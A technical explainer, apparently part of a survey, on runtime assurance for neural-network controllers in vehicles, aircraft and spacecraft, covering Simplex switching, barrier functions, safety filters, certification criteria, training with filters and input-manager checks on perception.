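The car's recoverable set could be calculated with one line of algebra, but most systems have no such formula. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, complain that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified backup controller and a correct switching rule. This skips what may be the hardest part of the design. They mention two standard methods for that part, barrier certificates and reachability analysis.

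A barrier certificate is a function *h* of the state that is positive in every unsafe state and that the backup controller never allows to rise above zero. For the car, with *d* as its distance from the wall, one can use

*h* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *d*.

During full braking, the speed falls at rate *b* and the distance falls at rate *v*. The first term of *h* therefore falls at rate *v* while the second raises *h* at the same rate, so *h* stays constant. If *h* is zero or less when the backup controller takes over, it stays that way until the car stops. This proves that braking works from every such state without calculating any trajectories. However, someone has to find a suitable function, which may be hard to guess for a complicated aircraft model.

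Reachability analysis instead calculates where the backup controller could take the system. A program starts with a set of states and repeatedly calculates a set containing every state the system could reach in the next step. If the latest set lies entirely inside the earlier sets combined, the system can't reach any new states, and the program has found a fixpoint. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the backup controller will keep the system safe indefinitely when it starts from any state in them.

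The program has to store each set as a manageable shape, such as a box, that encloses the true set. The extra space in one box carries over into the next, so the errors build up. The boxes may grow until they include an unsafe state that the real system could never reach, or the program may never find a fixpoint. More complicated shapes fit the true sets better but make it harder to check whether one lies inside another. With simple shapes, the computed recoverable set will often leave out states from which the backup controller could recover, so the monitor will take over more often than necessary.

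More computing power won't remove this problem completely. Clark and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete modes, can reach a given region. This is true even for a very simple class of systems in which each variable changes at one of two constant rates. Practical tools therefore calculate conservative approximations.

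The other limit is the number of variables in the system. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports that designers can calculate a backup controller and its switching rule directly if the system's equations and limits are linear, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. If designers instead divide the range of each variable into ten, a system with six variables has a million cells. The paper's simulation of 15 aircraft has 240 variables in total, which would give 10²⁴⁰ cells.

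### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan in operation

Mehmood and colleagues avoid calculating the recoverable set. Their monitor, which they call the decision module, doesn't need to know that the backup controller works throughout a region. It only checks that one particular plan works from the current state. In each cycle:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to make a plan that should bring the system to safety.
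3. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the system. It accepts the plan only if the system would remain safe throughout and for ever after, with the last command repeated.
4. If the decision module accepts the plan, it stores it and sends its first command, which is the one the untrusted controller proposed. Otherwise it sends the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

Suppose the car is 12.5 metres from the wall and the network commands it to hold 10 m/s for 0.2 seconds. Holding that speed and then braking to a stop takes 12 metres, so the decision module accepts the plan. In the next cycle, the car is 10.5 metres away and the network sends the same command. This would again take 12 metres, so the decision module rejects it and follows the stored plan, braking to a stop in 10 metres. The worst-case rule would already have taken control from the network at 12.5 metres.

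The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and the decision module replaces that plan only with another safe one, so a safe plan is always available. The backup controller can be uncertified, slow or even wrong, because only the decision module and its model of the system have to be correct.

#### Robots and F-16s

In the first experiment, simulated robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 apart. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting short the calculations that optimise the robots' paths. With seven robots, at the eleventh step, the backup controller proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten plans. All the robots still reached their targets,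 and no two came closer than 1.724.

The second experiment used simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew straight towards its centre. The backup controller consisted of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues applied it to larger groups. They compared the networks acting alone and under Black-Box Simplex, which required a separation of 1,500 feet.

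| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe by themselves but sent the aircraft on unnecessarily wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly much straighter. With 15 aircraft, they circled each other as if on a roundabout, which nobody had programmed them to do.

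The half-foot margin in the last case would mean little in real flight, because the simulation left out wind and model errors. The calculation may also have been too slow for real use. On a laptop, the program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so 15 aircraft would run at under four times real time. The aircraft needed about 56 seconds to reach the centre of the circle. Checking a plan of that length would take about 15 seconds, but the controllers chose new manoeuvres every two seconds. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe during the check, but the untrusted controller could not steer them. Mehmood and colleagues used a Python program, and faster code might solve this.

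The check was also timed for seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, and separately with small disturbances at each step. In both cases the decision module has to follow sets of states instead of single trajectories, which took only about 2 milliseconds. However, the robots' equations are linear, and the test measured computing time, not whether the robots could still complete the crossing. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't correct for errors. If the speed estimate is wrong by 0.1, the position will be wrong by a further 0.3 after three seconds, and the decision module has to allow for this.

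The test for "safe for ever after" also needs care. For the robots, the decision module requires that their straight-line paths after the end of the plan do not cross. If two robots travel in the same direction on parallel lines 1 apart, with the faster one behind, their paths never cross, but the faster robot will pass the other at a distance of 1, well below the required 1.7. Robots dispersing from a circle are unlikely to do this. In another application, the same gap in the test would invalidate the guarantee, because the proof assumes that the decision module accepts only safe plans.

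A builder who adopted this design would no longer have to certify the backup controller but would have to certify a more complicated monitor. The monitor contains a simulator of the vehicle and must finish on time. F3269-21 also requires an assured backup controller, so the builder would presumably have to argue that a stored plan counts as one once an assured component has checked it.

### Adaptive Simplex: enlarging the recoverable set

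Maderbacher and colleagues keep the verified backup controller and start with the recoverable set they can prove before operation, even if it is small. When the untrusted controller's next command would take the system outside this set, the program checks whether the backup controller could recover from the resulting states. If it could, the program adds those states to the set and allows the command. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*. The 2025 version adds a procedure for repairing the backup controller.

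They explain both steps with a quantity *x* that must stay between −3 and 8. The initial analysis proves that the backup controller is safe for the set of values from −1 to 2. The untrusted controller then tries to raise *x* to 4. The analysis shows that the backup controller can still keep *x* within its limits, so the set grows to −1 to 4. When the untrusted controller tries to reach 6, the extension fails because the backup controller would let *x* rise past 8. The repair procedure searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set and finds that two "down" commands are enough. It adds them to the backup controller, and another repair extends the set to 8.

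Enlarging the set removes only unnecessary takeovers. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, an untrusted controller kept pouring water in. It soon needed no further extensions of the set, but the backup controller still had to intervene often because the tanks would otherwise have overflowed.

Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The initial analysis took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. An ordinary check of whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds, and an attempt to extend the set took less than a second. The number of extensions was high in the first lap and then levelled off at about 40 per lap. Extensions continued because the car never returned to exactly the same position.

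The program analyses a box of states around the one it needs, so that each proof is useful for later laps. Larger boxes require fewer proofs but lead to more takeovers, because they are more likely to include a state from which the backup controller can't recover. Over 15,000 cycles, the smallest boxes led to 2,945 extensions and 123 takeovers, while boxes four times as wide led to 803 extensions and 268 takeovers.

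In the model, the car could change speed instantly, so its braking distance was zero, even though braking distance mattered most in front of the wall. With realistic brakes, the backup controller would have to act much earlier, and the analysis would need to track more variables.

A proof that takes most of a second is also too slow for a controller that needs a command every 20 milliseconds. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that the system use the backup controller in the meantime and add the result to the recoverable set later. They recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment, because repairs take even longer. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone. Making repairs before deployment would also make certification easier, because a backup controller changed in flight would no longer be the one the regulator had approved.

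### Returning control

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original Simplex disabled the untrusted controller after an unrecoverable command until someone re-enabled it by hand. This is safe, but a single mistake would end most missions. F3269-21 therefore requires the monitor to support switching back to the complex function.

Returning control to the network as soon as the switching condition passes again can cause rapid switching. Suppose the car's monitor decides every 0.2 seconds and its decisions take effect at once. At 10 m/s and 12.8 metres from the wall, the car fails the test, which requires 12.86 metres, so the backup controller brakes. After 0.2 seconds, the car is moving at 9 m/s and is 10.9 metres from the wall. The test now requires 10.68 metres, so the network gets control back and accelerates. After another 0.2 seconds, the car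 is moving at 9.4 m/s and is 9.06 metres from the wall. The test now requires 11.52 metres, so the backup controller brakes again.

The car is still safe, since it needs only 8.84 metres to stop, but the ride would be very unpleasant. F3269-21 requires designers to prevent adverse transients, such as a control surface snapping from one position to another when the source of the command changes. It only recommends preventing frequent switching. Designers can reduce both problems by adjusting an unsafe command slightly instead of replacing the whole controller.

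Designers can also make the rule for returning control stricter than the rule for taking it away. If the monitor uses a one-second delay in the car's formula when checking whether to return control, the backup controller keeps braking for 1.8 seconds, until the car has slowed to 1 m/s. This stops the repeated switching but leaves the backup controller in control for longer.

Desai and colleagues build this into their framework by defining a "safer" set, from which no controller could leave the recoverable set within 2Δ. The untrusted controller regains control only when the system is in the safer set. They also require the backup controller to eventually bring the system into that set, since otherwise the untrusted controller might never regain control. A longer interval Δ widens the gap between the two sets and keeps the backup controller in control for longer, while a shorter one may allow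 more frequent switching.

A backup controller that can only brake does not always meet this requirement. With the one-second rule, a stationary car needs 1.4 metres of free space before control can return, so a car that stops closer to the wall than that is stuck. Phan and colleagues gave their simulated rover a more capable backup controller, which stops the rover, turns it in a randomly chosen safe direction and drives it until there is enough space. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup controller takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. Control returns only when every sensor shows at least 0.81 metres of free space, which rules out another takeover for the next four time steps.

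Phan and colleagues used a different rule for returning control in other experiments. The monitor simulates the neural controller for some time ahead and returns control if the simulation shows no need for a takeover. This can return control earlier because it considers what the network would probably do instead of the worst it could do. The ordinary switching test still runs in every cycle, so if the prediction about the untrusted network is wrong, the backup controller takes over again and the system remains safe.

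### Neural Simplex: retraining after a takeover

An unchanged network may well repeat its mistake as soon as it regains control, so Neural Simplex retrains it while the backup controller is in charge. The network still calculates a command in each cycle, but the command runs in a simulation instead of on the vehicle. The training algorithm penalizes the network heavily if the command would have led to an unrecoverable state, and otherwise scores it on performance.

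Phan and colleagues started their rover from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles. The backup controller took over in 456 of these runs and was in control for about 71,000 time steps, each producing one update to the network. The researchers then tested successive versions of the network without the backup controller, using the same 1,000 starting positions for each version.

| Updates after initial training | Runs that would have needed a takeover | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
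|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations the network handles badly. The improvement wasn't steady. After 20,000 updates, the network made fewer unrecoverable moves but ran out of time more often, and its average score was slightly worse than before retraining. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the table doesn't show how well the retrained network would do with a different layout.

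Phan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup controller can turn the pump off but can't remove insulin already in the body, so it must take over well before the patient's blood glucose becomes dangerously low. The neural controller, which they had deliberately undertrained, triggered a takeover in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

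The way training treats unsafe commands strongly affects how often the trained network issues them. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on a simulated inverted pendulum. In one, the backup controller replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own unrecoverable command, with a penalty, and the backup controller then ended the run safely. They tried each method with two training algorithms and tested every resulting network 1,000 times. The networks that had learned from replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every test, on average after about 15 of the 500 time steps. The networks trained with penalties never issued one. The first group had presumably never learned that their own commands were bad, because the backup controller had always replaced them. A developer who trains a network with the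 run-time protection switched on should therefore record each intervention as a failure in the training data.

Retraining can remove only the errors that the switching test detects. If the test overestimates the strength of the brakes, the network receives no penalty for driving too close to the wall, and it may learn to do so because the route is shorter. This is one way training could produce the effect that Terrosi and colleagues looked for, in which a monitor becomes less effective as the controller improves.

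## Correcting the learning controller's commands

A backup controller replaces the learning controller's command completely, even if that command was only slightly unsafe. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible. In each cycle, the filter:

1. reads the system's state and the command that the learning controller proposes;
2. tests the command against a safety constraint; and
3. passes the command on if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise sends the closest command that does.

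Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this active set invariance filtering. A set of states is invariant if the system never leaves it once inside, and the filter adjusts commands to keep the system in such a set. The filter replaces the switch in the run-time assurance loop. Hobbs and colleagues note that the first edition of ASTM F3269 was based on switching and that the second allows for filters.

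### The car in front of the wall, with a filter

Suppose again that the car is 12.5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds. The network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². The worst-case switch needs 12.86 metres at this speed, so it brakes fully.

The filter tests the actual request. If the car accelerates at *a* for 0.2 seconds, it will be 10.5 − 0.02*a* metres from the wall and moving at 10 + 0.2*a* m/s. It can still stop in time if

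(10 + 0.2*a*)²/10 ≤ 10.5 − 0.02*a*.

With *a* = 2, the car would need 10.82 metres to stop but would have only 10.46. The largest acceleration that passes the test is about 1.18 m/s², so the filter sends that value.

| | Worst-case switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration sent | −5 m/s² | 1.18 m/s² |
| Speed after 0.2 s | 9 m/s | 10.24 m/s |
| Distance to the wall | 10.6 m | 10.48 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 8.1 m | 10.48 m |

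Both commands keep the next state recoverable, but the switch's command leaves a margin of 2.5 metres and the filter's leaves none. After the filter's command, only full braking will pass the test in the next cycle, so this filter delays the hard braking by 0.2 seconds without making it gentler. For a smoother ride, the constraint has to tighten gradually as the car approaches the limit.

### The optimisation problem and the barrier condition

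Let *u* be the command that the learning controller proposes, *a* the command that the filter sends, and *U* the set of commands that the actuators can carry out. The filter solves this problem in each cycle:

minimise ‖*a* − *u*‖² over all *a* in *U*, subject to *c*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) ≥ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *N*.

Here ‖*a* − *u*‖² is the squared distance between the two commands, *x* is the current state, and each *c*ᵢ expresses one of the *N* safety constraints.

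Designers usually build the constraints from a control barrier function *h*(*x*), which is zero or positive in the states where the filter should keep the system and negative elsewhere. (The barrier certificate for the backup controller had the opposite sign.) Suppose the system moves according to

*ẋ* = *p*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*a*,

where *ẋ* is the rate at which the state changes, *p*(*x*) is the part of that change that happens without any command, and *G*(*x*) describes the effect of the command. The barrier condition is

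∇*h*(*x*) · (*p*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*a*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇*h*(*x*) gives the change in *h* for a small change in each state variable, so the first term is the rate at which *h* changes under command *a*. The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. At the boundary of the set, where *h* = 0, the condition means *h* can't decrease, so the system can't leave the set. Further inside, *h* may decrease, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as *h* approaches zero.

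For the car, let *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. Under acceleration *a*, this changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*). If the designer chooses α(*h*) = γ*h*, with γ a positive constant, the barrier condition for a moving car becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

| γ, per second | Where the filter starts to limit a request for 2 m/s², at 10 m/s | Acceleration sent at 12.5 m |
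|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 m | −3.75 m/s² |
| 2 | 17 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 4 | 13.5 m | 0 |

A small γ makes the filter intervene early and gradually, while a large γ lets the network's commands through unchanged for longer and then corrects them more abruptly. The length of the cycle limits how large γ can be. With γ = 5, the formula allows 1.25 m/s² at 12.5 metres. This satisfies the condition when the filter calculates it, but if the car holds that acceleration for 0.2 seconds, the remaining gap is 3 centimetres shorter than the distance it needs to stop. A builder therefore has to check the whole cycle, as in the first calculation, or add a margin.

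The choice of *h* also matters. If the designer used only the distance, *h* = *d*, its rate of change would be −*v* regardless of the network's command. The command would not appear in the condition, so the filter could not enforce the condition by adjusting the command. Hobbs and colleagues refer designers to extended barrier functions for such cases.

### Explicit and implicit filters

An explicit filter uses a formula for *h* that the designer found beforehand. For a complicated aircraft, finding that formula is as hard as finding the recoverable set.

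An implicit filter instead requires a backup controller and a small set of states that are easy to prove safe, called the backup set. For the car, this could be every state in which it is stopped short of the wall. In each cycle, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state. It applies one barrier condition to each point on the simulated path, to keep the path safe, and another to the last point, to keep it in the backup set. It also calculates how a small change in the current state would shift every later point, which lets it determine how much to change the command. Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject the command.

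Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that must not spin too fast. A tumbling spacecraft's spin rate can change even with its thrusters off, so one that is within the limit now may not stay there. But its rotational energy stays constant without thrust, so a limit on energy is easy to enforce because zero torque always satisfies it. In their simulation, low-energy states form the backup set, and the backup controller slows the spin. The filter simulates three seconds of slowing and checks 61 points, spaced 0.05 seconds apart. The path could break the limit between two points, but the designer can tighten the constraints enough to rule this out.

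The explicit and implicit filters behaved almost identically on a simple model of a vehicle approaching an obstacle. The choice between them depends mainly on whether the designer finds it easier to calculate a safe set or to build a backup controller. In theory, an explicit filter doesn't need a backup controller, but Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one in case the filter finds no solution.

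### What the filter depends on

A filter that allows as much as possible makes model errors more dangerous, because it lets the system go up to the limit. Suppose the car's brakes achieve only 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, a 10% error. After the filter has allowed acceleration of 1.18 m/s² for one cycle, the car brakes fully and still hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. If it had braked from 12.5 metres, as the switch required, it would have stopped with 1.4 metres to spare. A filter designed for 4.5 m/s² would have changed the request to gentle braking at 1.33 m/s² instead of letting the car speed up.

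A robust filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance in a specified set. This gives infinitely many constraints, but if the set is a box or another flat-sided shape, the filter only has to check the set's corners. A robust filter intervenes earlier than a non-robust one, and the builder still has to justify the size of the set.

Learning the model from data doesn't remove this problem. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter with a learned model on six simulated tasks. The filter worked for a pole balanced on a cart and for a simple quadrotor, where its *h* stayed positive once training was under way. In the other tasks, the estimated model error was so large that almost any command satisfied the constraint, so the filter was effectively inactive. This can't be detected from the intervention count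 alone, because a filter may also never intervene when the controller behaves well.

The filter must also finish its calculation before the command is due. The barrier condition is linear in *a*, so the filter solves a quadratic program, which is a well-understood problem. With one command and one upper limit, as in the car, the answer is the smaller of the two. An aircraft with several control surfaces and dozens of points to check needs a general solver, and the builder must certify that solver and prove a limit on its running time. Hobbs and colleagues point out that limits on weight, power and radiation tolerance restrict the computers on board, which may favour a simpler method over an optimal one.

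Finally, some command in *U* must satisfy all the constraints in every state that the filter permits. The car meets this requirement because full braking keeps *h* constant. But suppose a second constraint forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² because a lorry is close behind. Each constraint can be satisfied alone, but when the car reaches its stopping distance, no command satisfies both. The designer then has to calculate a smaller safe set that accounts for both constraints, or decide which has priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical danger first, so it might cross a geofence to avoid the ground. In an interview reported in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), Hobbs called combining several safety systems one of the biggest current challenges.

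Even a filter that meets all these requirements can stop the system from doing its job. If a robot's controller steers straight at an obstacle on the way to its target, the closest safe command may be to stand still, and the robot gets stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and paths that run away without limit. Its method reduces the problem by tuning the controller and the filter together. In obstacle-avoidance experiments, this removed some resting points and kept the system safe, but the method covers only linear systems with linear controllers.

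### The filter and the military airworthiness criteria

The US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, implicitly assume that engineers can verify a controller directly against the vehicle. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking, Hobbs and colleagues looked for ways to satisfy these criteria with a neural-network controller whose commands pass through an explicit filter.

They designed a general architecture with four parts: the network, the filter, a component that sets the operating modes of both, and a recorder. They then reviewed the criteria relevant to autonomous control in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook. The handbook's verification methods were adequate for most of these criteria. Two required a different approach because it is impractical to verify everything the network might do.

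| Criterion | What it requires | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | An evaluation of the software to eliminate its contribution to hazards | Partly met, for hazards that the filter's constraints prevent |
| 15.2.3 | A plan for verifying all the functions of the integrated system | Can be met through an assurance argument, with no limitation identified |

The wording of these criteria can stay the same, but the certifying authority would have to accept indirect evidence. The main argument is that every command from the network passes through the filter, which sends only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. If the system is in the safe set now, the filter can find a command that keeps it there in the next cycle. This argument doesn't cover hazards outside the constraints, such as hitting a cyclist when the constraints only keep the car away from the wall, so the first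 criterion is only partly met.

The researchers count 51 pieces of evidence that the argument needs, and the largest group is proofs and mathematical analysis. For the car, someone would have to sign off on the safety constraint, compare the braking model with a more detailed simulation, specify the worst road conditions, document the delay, have experts review the derivation of *h*, and simulate corner cases and abnormal conditions. Most of this work concerns the filter and the vehicle, so the builder wouldn't necessarily have to repeat it after retraining the network.

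Rowanhill and colleagues worked with an abstract design and did not collect this evidence for an actual aircraft. They also ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6 on systems and control behaviour, where a neural controller might have more difficulty. Their work therefore offers a possible way to satisfy two awkward criteria, but it doesn't establish that a filtered network meets the whole handbook.

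### Training a controller behind a filter

Developers may want to keep the filter on during training, especially on real hardware, where a mistake could destroy the vehicle. But if the filter corrects all the controller's mistakes, the controller may never learn to avoid them.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this in simulation by adding and removing parts of the training set-up. They trained 880 controllers, ten for each combination of settings, and tested each one 100 times with run-time assurance and 100 times without it.

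One task was to keep a pendulum within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. In the other two, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another spacecraft and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. One of these tasks allowed movement in two dimensions and the other in three. The speed limit fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

They compared five ways of training:

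- without run-time assurance or a safety penalty;
- without run-time assurance, but with a penalty for breaking a safety limit;
- with run-time assurance and no penalty;
- with run-time assurance and a penalty for each intervention; and
- with run-time assurance, with the corrected command recorded as if the controller had chosen it.

For docking, they repeated this with explicit and implicit versions of both a switch and a filter. For the pendulum, they used only an implicit switch. They also used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns from commands its current controller has just chosen, while SAC reuses older experience and puts more emphasis on trying new commands. SAC hardly ever learned to dock, probably in part because the researchers reused rewards designed for PPO. The docking results below are therefore for PPO, with the explicit filter.

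| Task | Training | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Violations per run without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | No filter, penalty | 68% | 69% | 1.2 |
| 2D | Filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| 2D | Filter, penalty | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 3D | No filter, penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.3 |
| 3D | Filter, no penalty | 68% | 54% | 133 |
| 3D | Filter, penalty | 89% | 89% | 6.0 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on run-time assurance, and that this varies with the random numbers used in training. A penalty for interventions makes dependence less likely. A dependent controller can still have a high success rate. In the two-dimensional task, controllers trained with the filter and a penalty docked in 80% of runs without the filter, but they broke a safety limit 153 times per run, and the runs averaged only 391 steps.

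The penalty for interventions may have been too small. It was 0.001 for each step with an intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. In the two-dimensional task, these controllers triggered about 199 interventions per run with the filter on, which reduced their reward by only about 0.2. The penalty for breaking the speed limit was at least 0.1 per step, so the controllers trained without a filter had a much stronger incentive to be safe. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the intervention penalty's size for later work.

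Two-dimensional controllers trained with the same penalty, but with an explicit switch instead of the filter, docked in 88% of runs with the switch and 89% without it, and broke a limit only about once per run. The switch had intervened about once per run, compared with 199 times for the filter. Hamilton and colleagues think a switch leaves the controller more room to explore because it waits until the last moment to intervene, while a filter keeps making small corrections. They recommend an explicit switch for training. Implicit switches did less well. Even for controllers trained with the penalty, success in two dimensions fell from 73% with the switch to 46% without it.

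Recording the corrected command as the controller's own gave the worst results. Controllers trained this way with the explicit filter never docked in either version of the task, whether they ran with or without the filter. Similarly, in the pendulum experiments by Phan and colleagues, networks trained on replacement commands kept issuing unrecoverable ones. On Hamilton's pendulum, however, the result depended on the algorithm, as SAC learned well from corrected commands and PPO did not.

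In the three-dimensional task, the implicit filter intervened at nearly every step and almost completely prevented docking. Controllers trained with a penalty and no filter docked in 80% of runs on their own but in only 3% with this filter on. The filter was probably too restrictive or badly designed for the task, and better training could not have made up for that.

Overall, the most reliable method was to train without run-time assurance and penalise violations. If training must be safe from the start, Hamilton and colleagues recommend run-time assurance with a penalty for interventions.

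A safety case based on the worst-case assumption remains valid even if the controller depends on the filter, but that dependence matters if the filter fails. A controller that rarely needs correction might fly safely for hours without the filter, while one that breaks a limit in more than a third of its steps would be in danger almost immediately. The builder of the second controller can't claim the lower rescue rate that a good controller would justify.

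### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Two lines of later work deal differently with the controller's dependence on the filter. In one, developers train the controller to work without it. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares controllers trained with a filter, with safety rewards, with both or with neither. Those trained with only a filter did well with it on but much worse with it off. Those trained with both could reach their goal with the filter off. This supports the advice to add a penalty, and suggests that controllers become dependent when nothing in training signals that the filter has intervened.

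In the other approach, the filter stays on permanently and the controller learns to work with it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that filtering during training need not reduce the best performance a safe controller can reach, provided the same filter is used in operation. The proof concerns what is achievable in principle, so a particular training run may still fall short. A filter that blocks safe commands, as the implicit docking filter does, will still reduce performance.

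*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides some evidence that run-time assurance can help learning controllers communicate less often. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, so longer intervals mean less communication. Without run-time assurance, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. However, the experimenters removed the override and the penalty for triggering it at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

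Hobbs, Dunlap and colleagues have extended their spacecraft work to inspection, in which one spacecraft flies around another to examine it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) cites studies of run-time assured controllers that manage both position and orientation, and of teams of spacecraft that inspect a tumbling object. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites two further steps towards real hardware: a demonstration that used drones in place of spacecraft, and an analysis of how long the learned controllers and their run-time assurance take to compute on space processors. The timing analysis is directly relevant to whether a filter can meet its deadline in orbit. Hobbs also contributed to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026),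 on testing such systems in stages.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) applied the always-on approach to robots that compete against each other. The filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses a fallback controller if it finds none. The search has a fixed number of steps, which limits its computing time. Each robot trains with the filter it will use in operation, so it learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. But the safety test and the fallback are also learned, so in an aircraft the filter would be another untrusted component, and the builder would need a certified monitor and backup for it as well.

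## Learned perception and the monitor's need for trustworthy measurements

Every switching test and safety filter for the car in front of the wall needs the distance to the wall. If the car is 8 metres away and the monitor receives a reading of 20 metres, it will approve a command that causes a crash, even if its code and braking model are correct. Containment therefore works only if the assured parts receive measurements accurate enough to check the untrusted component.

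When the untrusted component is a controller, builders can usually give the monitor measurements that don't depend on it. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested learned controllers on a one-tenth scale racing car, including a network that turned camera images directly into steering angles. The monitor used the car's position, speed and heading, not the network's reading of the images, to calculate where the steering command could take the car. If that area overlapped known walls or obstacles, a safety controller took over until the network had produced safe commands for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds. Even if the network misread every image, the monitor would still catch the bad steering as long as the position and the map were right.

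A perception network outputs a measurement instead of a command, for example that an aircraft is 2 metres left of the runway centreline. If the aircraft is really 12 metres off, that value is dangerous, but the monitor can detect the error only by comparing it with another measurement of the same distance. For some quantities, there may be no other measurement. GPS can't detect a truck parked on the runway, for example, so a camera-based perception network might be the only means of doing so.

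Certifying a perception network directly is no easier than certifying a learned controller. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath add in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that these networks are sensitive to small changes in their surroundings.

### What the input manager catches and misses

Under F3269-21, a perception network's estimate may reach the monitor only after it passes the input manager's range and consistency checks. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers may build these checks into the other assured components instead, provided unassured data cannot corrupt the monitor.

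Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway 30 metres wide, pointing 2 degrees to the right of the runway's direction, so it should move right by about 0.17 metres each second. A network reports its distance from the centreline once a second. The input manager rejects any value above 15 metres and any change that differs from the expected one by more than 0.1 metres.

| Error in the network's estimate | Range check | Consistency check |
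|---|---|---|
| Reads 400 m | Catches it | Catches it |
| Jumps from 1 m to 4 m in one second | Misses it | Catches it |
| Is always 3 m too far left | Misses it | Misses it |
| Drifts by 0.05 m every second | Misses it | Misses it |

The consistency check misses the constant error because it responds only to the change in error, *e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁, where *e*ₜ is the error at time *t*. It also misses the drift, which stays below the tolerance each second but adds up to 3 metres in a minute. A tighter tolerance would catch the drift sooner but reject more good readings, since real measurements are noisy.

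ASTM's definition of dynamic consistency calls for *independently* measured variables, and the check can fail completely without that independence. If the heading also came from the network, and the network's output for every image were that the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the two values would agree and the check would pass them even while the aircraft rolled off the runway.

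To catch a constant error, the input manager needs a separate position measurement, perhaps from GPS and a runway map. The accuracy of that measurement limits how small an error the input manager can reliably detect. If the GPS position may be wrong by 5 metres, a 3-metre error in the network's estimate can go unnoticed.

### The taxiing demonstration

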